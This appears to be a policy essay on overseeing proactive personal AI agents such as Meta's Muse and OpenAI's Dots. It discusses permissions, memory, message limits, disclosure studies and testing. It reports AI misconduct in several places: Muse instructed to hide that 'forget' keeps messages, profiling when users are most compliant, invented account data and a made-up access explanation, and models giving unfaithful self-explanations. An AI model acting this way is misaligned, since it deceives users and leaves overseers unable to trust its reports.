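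Some products already separate some of these controls. Dex's *Proactivity & Learning* describes a web browsing assistant with one switch for memory, another for proactive suggestions, and a list of sites where the user can disable it. A user can keep memory on and turn suggestions off, but turning off memory also turns off suggestions. OpenAI instead limits what ChatGPT stores. In *Your year with ChatGPT FAQs*, the company says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Training makes this behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, and most people's email contains a good deal about their health.

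### What reporters found in Muse

Meta's Muse is an example of what an agent can do when one broad permission covers everything. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and about people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. It infers goals that users "have not said out loud" and notes which kinds of prompt work best on them, such as "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM", an example given in the instructions. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings and said that Muse remembers what matters most to people so that it can help them.

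"Responds better" could mean that the user has time for her bills at ten, or that by then she is too tired to refuse. An agent that learns from responses can't distinguish between the two. An overseer should let it use a time that the user has chosen and forbid it to search for the time when she is most compliant. Limiting what an agent remembers about one user is not enough to enforce this, because Muse agents also pass on lessons with names and other identifying details removed. According to TIME, these lessons can include when nudges are most persuasive. Meta says it uses the lessons to improve the product and does not share them directly between users' agents.

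Meta employees have complained about messages they did not expect. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen of their internal posts for Reuters. Many came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse. One employee, who regularly received fishing weather and tide times from Muse, found balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab added to the end of a message. He had never connected a bank account to Muse or discussed banking with it, and feared the balances were somebody else's. Meta said that in many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, the model had made up the information, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

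The same limit would have prevented the message in either case. If the software requires every unprompted message to cite a source that the user has made available for that purpose, a user with no connected bank receives no bank balances, whether the model invented them or took them from another user's account. This rule would also block good guesses, such as a reminder about a bill that the agent inferred from last year's pattern, but that seems acceptable if it keeps users from receiving a stranger's balance.

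Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she had not knowingly given Muse access to it. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read Android push notifications, which can contain the text of a message. Reuters reproduced this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On an Apple laptop, Muse reached Signal messages through the accessibility and screenshot tools. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant.

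A user can give an assistant access to her notifications during setup without realising that they include her sister's messages. Permissions should therefore name the source as a person would ("your Signal messages"), as well as the technical route to it. If the user has not given the assistant access to Signal, no tool should pass it anything from Signal.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, had criticised Muse before these posts became public. In EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder jokes that Meta markets Muse to collect as much data as possible. She also warns that people may take the word "agent" to mean that the software has a duty to act in their best interest, which it does not. An agent needs data to be useful, so collecting a lot of it proves little about Meta's motives. The warning about duty is stronger,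 because a user who believes the agent owes her loyalty will give it more access than she would give a shop.

Users can sometimes give an assistant less access. Muse can have its own email address, and Bell (2026) points out in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* that this lets people share particular messages without sharing the whole inbox. Ines could forward only the insurance letters, but then Muse couldn't warn her about the forged invoice unless she thought to forward the invoice too.

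### People who never signed up

Ines can change her own settings, but her client can't change them on his own behalf. TIME reports that Muse keeps pages on people who don't use it, with details such as how they met the user, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their circle. According to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), WIRED also found instructions for hourly updates about the people in a user's life. Krištopaitytė (2026) says in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that there is no way to opt out.

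If each of the invented assistant's 20,000 users corresponds with 150 people, the assistant could hold three million such pages. Several pages, each based on a different user's inbox, may describe the same person, who will have seen none of them.

A complete ban on storing information about outsiders would make the assistant nearly useless, since it could not record who is coming to Thursday's meeting. Honouring an opt-out register, which sounds fairer, would require the provider to match names and addresses across all its users' memories. This matching would weaken the separation between accounts that protects everybody, and it would be close to impossible if memories were encrypted with a key held only by the user. The Irish regulator's recent statement, as noted earlier, covers only training models on such messages.

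A limit on use is more practical. The assistant may store what an outsider's message says about a shared task, such as the new time of a meeting, and use it to start a conversation about that task. It may not build a character sketch of the outsider, or start a conversation from something he said about his own health, money or family. This limit would rule out some help that users would welcome. If the client mentions that his wife is in hospital, many users would be grateful if the assistant offered to move the meeting and send a card, but it could suggest the card only if Ines brought up the illness herself.

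### Which topics to close

Some topics should stay closed until the user opens them, because a bad message about them does much more harm than a good one does good. The agent may not raise a closed topic, but it can still answer questions about it.

| Topic | Closed at first | What a user might open | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Symptoms, sleep, weight, mood, pregnancy | "Remind me of my tablets at eight" | A possible medical emergency |
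| Money | Investments, loans, spending habits | Due dates of bills | Suspected fraud |
| Relationships | Quarrels, dating, estrangement, bereavement | Birthdays | None based on inference |
| Politics | Parties, candidates, causes | Election dates | None |

When a user raises a topic, an assistant should treat that as permission to bring up only that narrow topic later. One question about a headache does not permit unprompted advice on health in general, and connecting a bank account to see a spending chart does not invite comments on the spending. This limit matters more as products combine these subjects. OpenAI now offers health summaries, connections to bank accounts and credit monitoring inside ChatGPT. The credit monitoring can alert people to changes such as a new account in their name. Permission for these alerts is suitably narrow because the user knows what she will hear about.

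A closed topic can also block too much. Ines's physiotherapy appointment concerns her health, so a crude filter would suppress the message about the clash. The assistant can avoid this by treating appointments as calendar entries. It can then say that two overlap, but it can't ask about her knee. On a locked screen, it should also leave out the word "physiotherapy", since a colleague or a violent partner may see the message first.

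Relationships need particular care because people fall out of contact for many reasons. "You haven't spoken to your sister for three weeks" may be a kind reminder, but Ines may be avoiding her sister for good reason, and the assistant often won't be able to tell from Ines's mail.

Even a neutral reminder to vote can influence an election if the provider chooses who receives it. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. In *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated that the message produced some 340,000 extra votes, most of them from friends of the people who saw it. The effect on each person was tiny, but a provider that sent such reminders mainly to users with certain opinions could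 still change a close result. Everyone who lets an assistant bring up election dates should therefore get the same reminder at the same time.

### Exceptions for emergencies

An exception for emergencies lets the agent raise a topic the user has closed. Because providers have a reason to interpret the exception broadly, it should list the emergencies it covers (fraud in progress, a possible collapse, immediate physical danger) and apply only when the user can still do something about them. A high cholesterol result is serious but should not qualify, because it can wait until the user asks.

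An assistant needs separate rules for contacting its user and for contacting anyone else. In early 2023, Richtel reported in *My Watch Thinks I'm Dead* that emergency dispatchers in Colorado were receiving many automatic calls from phones and watches that had misclassified skiers' tumbles as serious accidents. Such false alarms take dispatchers away from people who need them.

Suppose one of the assistant's 20,000 users collapses in a given week, and the watch data flags her and 20 others who only sat down hard. If the assistant calls an ambulance for all of them, 20 of the 21 calls are unnecessary. If it first asks "Are you all right?" and waits a minute, and 18 of the 20 answer, it makes only three calls, one of which is needed, but the woman who collapsed waits a minute longer. An overseer can reduce the harm further by having the assistant call someone the user has named in advance, though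 that person may not pick up.

Signs of suicidal thoughts are the hardest case. If Ines tells the assistant that she wants to die, it must respond, even if the topic is closed. Poor sleep and cancelled dinners are only weak evidence, and a message about suicide could frighten or shame her if she is merely busy. A safer rule lets the assistant override a closed topic only in response to what she has told it herself.

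### Stricter defaults for children

Both large products exclude children for now. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Muse is for people aged 18 and over, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* sets the same minimum age for Dots. Some teenagers will use them anyway, and other companies may build agents for families.

For a child, the agent should start with memory across conversations off, all four topics closed, and no unprompted messages at night or during lessons. It should never write first to offer company. OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT, introduced in September 2025, provide some of these limits by letting a parent set quiet hours and turn off memory for a teenager's linked account. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it sees signs that the teenager is in acute distress, and it accepts that some alerts will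 be mistaken.

Parents should not be able to give the assistant permission, on a child's behalf, to raise every topic unprompted. A fifteen-year-old who has asked about being gay, or about violence at home, could be in danger if the assistant mentioned it on a shared family screen. An alert to a parent should state that the child may need help without repeating what the child wrote.

### How often the agent may write

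A daily cap is the simplest limit, but it blocks fewer messages than people expect. On the figures in the previous section, the assistant sends a message at 26% of its five daily decision points, an average of 1.3 messages per user per day. If every user were alike and the five decisions were independent, a cap of three would affect only 1.8% of users on a given day, or about 360 of the 20,000. The cap is more useful when something goes wrong. If a faulty update made the assistant send a message at every decision point, a cap of three would cut the total from 100,000 messages a day to 60,000, which is still far too many but would give the provider time to notice.

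A cap can also block the wrong messages. If the assistant may send three messages a day and uses them all by noon on exercise tips, it can't warn the user about the calendar clash at 14.00. Fraud warnings should not count towards the cap, and the assistant should keep one message in reserve for the afternoon. The overseer should count subjects rather than notifications, since a provider can otherwise fit five suggestions into one notification. A count of notifications would have missed the two bank balances that followed the tide times.

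A more basic problem with caps per app is that they don't limit the total number of messages a person receives. If Ines uses six services and each sends at most three messages a day, she can still receive 18, or about one every 53 minutes of a sixteen-hour day. Each provider could truthfully say that it is restrained, but none can fix the problem alone because none knows how many messages the others have sent.

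The phone's operating system could keep a shared count, since every notification passes through it. The weakness is that each service would label its own messages, as apps already do when they use Apple's "time sensitive" label to get notifications through after the user has silenced the rest. Alternatively, a single agent could collect all the notifications and decide which ones Ines sees. But it would need to read them all, which is the access that alarmed Meta's employees, and its provider could put rivals' messages at the bottom. The phone is the better place for the count, and a user could set a total of six notifications a day and give most of them to the services she values.

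A cap on messages also has to cover texts, emails and notifications together, because somebody who silences the ChatGPT app but has turned on texting would still hear from her Dot.

Quiet hours work best if the user sets them and the agent can't change them. A night nurse may want silence from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., but an agent that learned the hours from her replies could end up sending nudges after ten, as in Muse's example. Few countries have laws about notifications at night, so limits on them are largely up to the provider. Warnings about a payment the user is making don't need an exemption from quiet hours in practice, because she is already awake.

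Batching means holding messages and delivering them together at set times. In the best-known experiment on it, *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being*, Fitz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all, and asked them about their days in a diary. After two weeks, those with three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than those who got notifications as usual. Hourly batches made much less difference.

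People who got no notifications had few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and more fear of missing out. Turning notifications off may not reduce phone use either, because people who expect something important will look for it. In *Beyond the Buzz* (2024), Dekker and colleagues had people turn off notifications for a week and found no clear fall in how long they used their phones or how often they checked them.

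These experiments covered all notifications, including messages from friends, so silence from an AI assistant may cause less anxiety. The participants also knew which treatment they had and rated themselves. Three batches a day is still a sensible default for routine messages, because the delay rarely matters. If the invented assistant delivered messages at 8.00, 13.00 and 18.00, Ines would hear about the clash at 13.00, an hour earlier than under the previous rule, provided she was out of her meeting. Warnings about a forged invoice or a change of platform ten minutes before the train leaves can't wait for a batch.

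### When a user dismisses a message

Ines may swipe a message away because she dislikes it, has already dealt with it or wants a clear screen. A provider that wants more contact will assume she wanted a clear screen. An overseer should require the provider to assume she disliked the message, because she can reopen a subject in seconds but would be annoyed every week by one that was wrongly continued.

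Each subject should be narrow, so that dismissing a message by mistake blocks little else. Dismissing a tip about running stops further tips about running but not reminders to take tablets. Dismissing a reminder about Friday's insurance claim stops further reminders of that claim but not of other deadlines. If the user taps "no", the subject stays closed until she reopens it. If she only swipes the message away, the assistant might be allowed to ask once more after a month. The settings should list closed subjects so that she can find any she closed by accident.

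### How much control people want

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is safest to make an agent ask before everything, in a study of 450 people in the United States. Participants gave real information about themselves, including facts they did not want the others in a simulated group chat to know. An agent then spoke for them in that chat, which was either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip.

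The team varied what the agent could see and when it needed approval, which made nine groups of 50. The agent could see everything the participant had provided, everything except the facts marked as private, or nothing. It asked for approval of every message, asked only when a second AI model detected something sensitive in the draft, or sent every message without asking.

People whose agent asked only about sensitive drafts felt more in control than people who approved every message, by 0.48 on the study's scale (plausible range 0.09 to 0.84). Their concern about privacy was also 0.79 lower, and their trust was 0.49 higher. People whose agent never asked did not differ significantly from those who approved everything. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research to support the likely explanation that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them, while an occasional request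 draws their attention to a sensitive draft.

People can feel in control and still miss mistakes. When the agent had full access, 68% of the people it asked only about sensitive drafts recognised that it had revealed something private, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. Each group had 50 people, so the gap between 68% and 62% is three people and could easily be chance. More worryingly, over a third of the people who saw and approved every message missed the leak.

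Withholding private facts from the agent helped more than any arrangement of approvals. Compared with giving the agent full access and requiring approval for every message, it lowered concern by 1.39 and raised trust by 0.88. An overseer who has to prioritize should limit the information the agent receives before deciding when it must ask for approval.

The second model also made errors, raising only three false alarms across 2,250 messages but missing 61 leaks, about one in six. A filter for closed topics would probably make similar mistakes, so the provider should test it on real messages and publish how many closed-topic messages it misses. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and involved messages to other people. For messages to the user, the nearest equivalent is for the assistant to ask before first raising a closed topic, but not before giving ordinary reminders.

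### What users can set in Muse and Dots

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The user connects apps, or forwards chosen emails to Muse's own address | Starts from ChatGPT's memory, and the user connects further apps |
| Acting alone | Asks before sensitive actions | The user decides what it may do alone, and it asks before sensitive actions |
| Memory | The user can read and export Muse's files, or tell it to "forget" something | The user can review and delete what ChatGPT remembers |
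| Contact | Writes in a chat window | The user can pause it at any time and must turn on texting |

Muse is unusually open with users who look for its files, but TIME doubts that most users know the files exist. TIME found a worse problem with the "forget" command, which may leave the original message in the chat. Muse is instructed not to point this out. Keeping the message is defensible, since people may want a record of their conversations, but hiding this leaves them with a false belief about what they have deleted.

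A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Keverenge notes, but it begins with whatever ChatGPT already remembers. A user who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to remember her diabetes so that it would suggest better recipes did so before any Dot could text her. A provider that turns a chatbot into a proactive agent should ask users again which memories the agent may use to start a conversation, and treat no answer as a refusal.

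ChatGPT offers something close to this, at least in chats. *ChatGPT's New 'Dreaming' Memory, Explained* says users can edit the summary of what it remembers and tell it which topics to bring up and when, for example "don't mention my gym routine unless I ask". This is the third permission, set in ordinary language, and it would suit Dots well. But the user has to think of each topic herself, probably after an unwelcome message, and rely on a language model to follow her instruction.

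The pause button is more dependable, but it stops every message. If Ines pauses her assistant to stop its sleep tips, she also loses the reminder about her insurance claim. She may not feel better for it either, judging by the people in Fitz's experiment who received nothing.

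## Telling users why they were contacted

A message can stay within every limit and still puzzle the person who gets it. If Ines doesn't know that a suggestion to go to bed early came from her watch, she can't judge how good the guess is or tell which permission to withdraw. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) retells the case of the woman whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal. If the reminder had named its source, such as a notification on her phone, she would have known what to switch off.

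### What to disclose, and when

The provider can explain itself when the user signs up, in each message, and afterwards.

The sign-up notice should cover what applies to every message: which events can prompt one, who pays the provider and for what, what the agent's training rewards, and whether the provider tests messages on its users. One sentence is enough to disclose the tests, such as "We sometimes hold back a message at random to find out whether it helps." The tests still work after this disclosure because users don't know which messages the provider held back. But few people read sign-up notices, and they go out of date. The provider should resend the notice, with the change marked, before a new kind of data or a new paying partner starts to influence messages.

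Each message should tell the user why it came now, which data the agent used, whether anyone profits, and how to stop similar messages. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) suggests the EU's rules on political advertising as a template for disclosure by persuasive chatbots. Those rules require an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if personal data guided the targeting, to explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. The requirement to explain targeting suits personal agents well because they target every message they send.

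Afterwards, the user needs a history with the full reason for each message. At 1.3 messages a day, Ines gets about 39 a month, few enough to read through. A list also shows her patterns that a single message can't, such as most of her sleep tips arriving on the same evenings as shop offers. The assistant stays silent at about 111 decision points a month, and the history could show these as a count that she can open for details. If she had paid a forged invoice, she would want to open it to check whether the assistant had noticed. Because the history reveals so much about her, it needs its own lock, and anything she deletes from the assistant's memory should also be deleted from the history.

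### The bedtime suggestion, in full and in short

Suppose the assistant has asked Ines whether she wants suggestions about her sleep, and she has said yes. A full disclosure could read:

> You've slept badly three nights running. How about bed by eleven?
>
> Your watch recorded less than six hours of sleep on each of the last three nights, and the assistant guessed from this that you are sleeping badly. It may be wrong. The watch sometimes confuses sleep with lying still, and it can't show why you were awake.
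>
> You agreed to sleep suggestions on 9 November. This one came at 18.00 because you chose that time for routine messages. Everyone who gets this suggestion gets the same wording.
>
> The assistant used your watch readings and nothing from your emails, calendar or purchases. Nobody paid for this message, and we earn nothing if you follow it.
>
> We are testing whether these suggestions help, so on some evenings we hold them back at random.
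>
> Stop sleep suggestions / Correct this guess / Delete this guess / Leave the test

Few people would want to read all this every time. A version for a phone notification could have two buttons, "Why this?" and "Stop these", under 80 characters of text:

> Your watch suggests three short nights. Bed by eleven? You agreed to sleep tips.

The short version reduces the warning about the watch to the word "suggests". It also leaves out the test, why the message came at 18.00, and which data the assistant did not use. Ines can find these by tapping "Why this?", but a provider should assume that most people will never do so.

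The short version doesn't mention money either. This is acceptable only if the provider always discloses any payment in the notification itself, so that Ines can assume nobody paid when she sees no disclosure. The notification about the running shoes has to include "Ad: the shop pays us if you buy", even if that leaves no room for the price. The button that stops the messages has to stay in the notification too.

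To protect Ines's privacy, a locked screen should show even less, such as "New suggestion from your assistant." This leaves out why she was contacted, but she can read the rest once she unlocks the phone.

### Whether influence survives disclosure

Designers have long worried that telling people about a nudge would stop it from working. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015), the study of end-of-life forms mentioned earlier. The participants, who were mostly well educated and about 50 years old on average, filled in a hypothetical form about five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Some forms had "comfort" already ticked for every treatment, and others had "prolong life" ticked.

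Among people who knew nothing about the preset answers, 46.9% of those whose form had comfort already ticked chose comfort, compared with 30.2% of those with the other form, a gap of about 17 points. Among people who had read about the preset answers first, the gap was about 10 points (50.7% and 41.2%), and the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments. After the first group had chosen, the researchers explained the preset answers to them and gave them a new form with nothing ticked, and a gap of 11 points remained.

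Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) studied contributions to climate protection and also concluded that a preset amount can be transparent and still work. In an early version of their paper, they called the findings on notices telling people that the preset might influence them "somewhat inconclusive". *Transparent by choice* reports that people go along with a website's preset more often when the site explains the preset's purpose.

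These results suggest that designers can be honest about a preset and still keep much of its influence, which should worry an overseer who expects honesty to protect people. In the end-of-life study, the warning removed less than half of the preset's influence. If the assistant offers Ines a gym booking with Thursday already filled in, Thursday will probably still be her most likely choice, even if the assistant tells her it chose the day.

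Labels that only identify the author as an AI have even less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (plausible range −1.73 to 1.96), although almost 95% of the people who saw the label believed it.

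Some research seems to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. But people can think less of a source and still be persuaded by it, so a provider can't show that a label protects users by showing that they trust the agent less.

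Telling people what a system is trying to do reduces its influence more than telling them it is an AI. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a model that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. A third group also saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. The AI label added little because 98–99% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they were talking to an AI.

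The equivalent of that card in an unprompted message would be a line such as "We chose these words because you replied to similar ones." A reader can then discount the wording. The experiment can't show which part of the card made the difference, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. Ines would see about 475 of these notices a year, and if they all look alike, she will soon stop reading them. The routine part should therefore be short, and any mention of a payment or an unusual use of her data should look different from the rest.

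A general warning can also change what people think of an AI without changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner and found it slightly less objective, but they were about as sure of being in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The researchers warn that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

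The banner described only what the chatbot might do, whereas the British card quoted the chatbot's actual instructions. That may explain part of the difference, though flattery may also be harder to discount than an argument about policy. Either way, "our partner pays us €6 if you buy these shoes" is a better disclosure than "we may receive commission".

### When disclosing an interest makes advice worse

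An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may then give worse advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) gives two reasons. Advisers expect clients to discount what they say, so they exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

In the experiment, 147 students took part in estimating the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to a partner, who saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away and then made an estimate. All partners earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their partner was accurate, while others earned more when their partner guessed too high. Some partners of the second group read a notice disclosing this, in large type under the advice. The table shows averages from Cain's doctoral dissertation,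 also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned more for | Advice | Partner's estimate | Partner's error | Partner's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

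When the notice appeared, advisers raised their suggestions by $4, but partners allowed for only about $2.50 more exaggeration than before. The partners' average estimate was very close to the true average only because guesses that were far too high balanced others that were far too low. The partners' typical error grew and their pay fell, while the advisers' pay rose from $1.50 to $1.86. Both changes in pay fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

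The students tended to undervalue the jars, so some of the inflated advice happened to be closer to the truth. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who earned more for high estimates suggested $236,137 when nobody disclosed this incentive, and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand.

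Some later experiments repeated the result, but others found no extra exaggeration, and sometimes disclosure made advisers more careful, especially where professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The British chatbot study may have the same weakness, because few real notices would state that the software was instructed to hide its purpose.

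An AI agent presumably feels no guilt that disclosing a commission could relieve, but its provider's staff may decide that a commission is acceptable because the notice mentions it. Training could also lead the agent to exaggerate. If a payment notice makes people less likely to tap on a suggestion, and training rewards taps, the agent may learn to describe the product more warmly whenever the notice appears. An overseer can check for this by comparing the wording of paid and unpaid suggestions for similar products.

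Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes how it can lower people's trust in advice and still make them more likely to follow it. Someone who knows that the adviser earns a commission may feel that rejecting the advice would deprive the adviser of that money. Experiments suggest that the pressure is weaker when someone other than the adviser makes the disclosure. The app should therefore show the payment in a plain label outside the assistant's text, rather than have a friendly assistant say "I earn a little if you buy these."

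Clear warnings can fail too. Cain's dissertation describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The students' answers moved towards the suggestions, and it made no significant difference whether the students had read that the numbers were random or that they came from someone who wanted a high answer. "Usually €150" could affect Ines in the same way, even with a label saying that the shop chose the figure. Knowing that the shop down the road sells the shoes for €105 would help her more than the label.

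Disclosure therefore informs people but may not protect them. An overseer should insist on it because Ines has a right to know who is paying, but adding a notice does not make it acceptable to send a message that should not be sent.

### Why the assistant's own explanation may be wrong

When Ines taps "Why this?", the simplest design passes her question to the language model that wrote the message. The model will produce a fluent answer, but that answer may have little to do with what caused the message. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model produces its account of a decision in a separate, later computation, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever drove the decision. The model may construct a plausible story from its earlier output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain itself may change the decision, and that its tendencies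 to please users and make things up can also affect the explanation.

Muse has already had this problem in public. In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., wrote that Muse had read his private messages without permission, and Meta denied it. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) describes trying to reproduce the access on his own Mac. The operating system blocked it unless the user had granted full disk access, so he is fairly confident that Muse did not get in without permission. But he concludes that Muse made up its first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications. By then it was very hard to reconstruct what had happened. A reliable record of where the text came from could have settled the matter.

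Models' explanations are not worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ only in age. A model decided the first case and explained its decision. Other models then predicted how it would decide the second, with and without having read the explanation. If the explanation revealed the real criteria, it should have improved the predictions. The paper measures the improvement as

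gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 30%, because the explanation would have removed 0.09 / 0.30 of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own decisions also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, so models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

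But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every one of the predicting models got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car drive on and said it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the sex of the victims had changed the decision. Most of the misleading explanations hid no such bias and seemed to come from difficulty in describing complicated criteria. All the models tested are now old, but among the commercial ones Mayne and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger models to explain themselves more faithfully.

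If the invented assistant gave badly misleading reasons at GPT-5.2's rate of 7.7%, about 2,000 of its 26,000 daily messages would contain one. Nobody knows whether the rate would be the same for personal advice. But Ines would accept a reason like "because you slept badly" without question, even if the assistant actually contacted her because she buys more when she is tired.

Ordinary software should write the reason for contacting the user, using what it recorded when the assistant made its decision: the event or review that prompted the decision, the data the model received, the permission the assistant relied on, and any payment. The language model can write the suggestion, but it shouldn't write or edit the explanation below it. An investigator can still question the model and treat its answers as leads to check.

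A record of this kind is most reliable for showing what the assistant did not use. If the software never passed Ines's purchases to the model, they can't have directly influenced that evening's message. The record is less reliable for showing which of the data the model received influenced the message. It can show that the model received three nights of sleep readings and estimated a 48% chance that Ines wanted the message, but it can't show why the model arrived at that estimate. "Based on your watch readings" is therefore more accurate than "because you slept badly", unless the provider has confirmed that poor sleep prompted the message.

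The provider can check a stated reason by changing one fact and running the decision again. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates the method with a man who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's judgement of him, the secrecy mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. For Ines, the provider would replace the three bad nights with three ordinary ones. If the assistant still suggests bed by eleven, the stated reason is wrong. Because a model's answers can vary by chance, the provider should run each version several times. It could do this for a random sample of messages each week and correct any kind of reason that often fails the check.

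Such a test reveals only the influence of the facts that someone thought to change. If training has led the assistant to favour suggestions that people answer late in the evening, that preference is built into the model and won't appear in any record of the data it received that day. The provider knows what it rewarded during training and should disclose this in the sign-up notice.

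## Testing whether the messages help

Ines may understand why the assistant suggested bed by eleven without knowing whether such suggestions help her, and the provider may not know either. After unusually short nights, people tend to return to their ordinary sleep with or without a suggestion. So if the provider finds that most people who got the suggestion after three short nights slept longer over the next three, that is little evidence that the suggestion helped.

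To find out what the message changed, the provider has to compare the nights after a message with nights when the assistant was ready to send one but, by chance, did not. Health researchers have run experiments like this for about ten years, mostly on messages about walking, sleep and drinking.

### How a micro-randomised trial works

An ordinary trial assigns each person once, for example to an app with reminders or to the same app without them. It can show whether the reminders help overall, but it reveals little about which ones help, or when. A micro-randomised trial instead decides by chance, many times for each person, whether to send a message. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, in *Micro-Randomized Trials*, proposed the design as a way to develop JITAIs, and *Missing data in microrandomized trials* counts more than 80 published studies that have discussed or used it since 2015. It has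 five steps:

1. Find the eligible decision points. The software drops moments when a message would be dangerous or useless. HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, sent nothing to people who were already walking, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*.
2. Decide by chance. At each eligible point, the software sends a message with a probability that the researchers fixed in advance, say 50%, and records that probability and the result.
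3. Measure the proximal outcome over a fixed period. HeartSteps counted steps in the next 30 minutes.
4. Compare the average outcome after a message with the average after silence. Because chance separated the two, the weather, people's moods and their workloads should roughly balance out.
5. Repeat the comparison for each week and each kind of situation, to see whether the effect fades or depends on the circumstances.

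A general assistant should also write its message before the software randomly decides whether to send it, and keep the message on record even if it isn't sent. Otherwise the provider would be comparing days when there was something to tell Ines with days when there was nothing.

Suppose 100 users take part for 30 days, with five decision points a day. That makes 15,000 points, and the assistant sends a message at half of them. The wanted action, such as settling a clash within two hours, follows 22% of the 7,500 messages and 20% of the 7,500 silences. The standard error, which measures how far such a gap typically strays by chance, is

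√(0.22 × 0.78 / 7,500 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 7,500) ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66 percentage points. The gap of 2 points is three times as large, so if all 15,000 points were independent, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

Messages that lead people to act more often may still not be worth sending. A gap of 2 percentage points means one extra action for every 50 messages. If each of the other 49 wastes 2 minutes, as in the earlier example, the extra action has to be worth at least 98 minutes of someone's time. Filing an insurance claim that would otherwise have lapsed is easily worth that much, but tidying a calendar slightly is not.

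### Why 15,000 points are worth less than they seem

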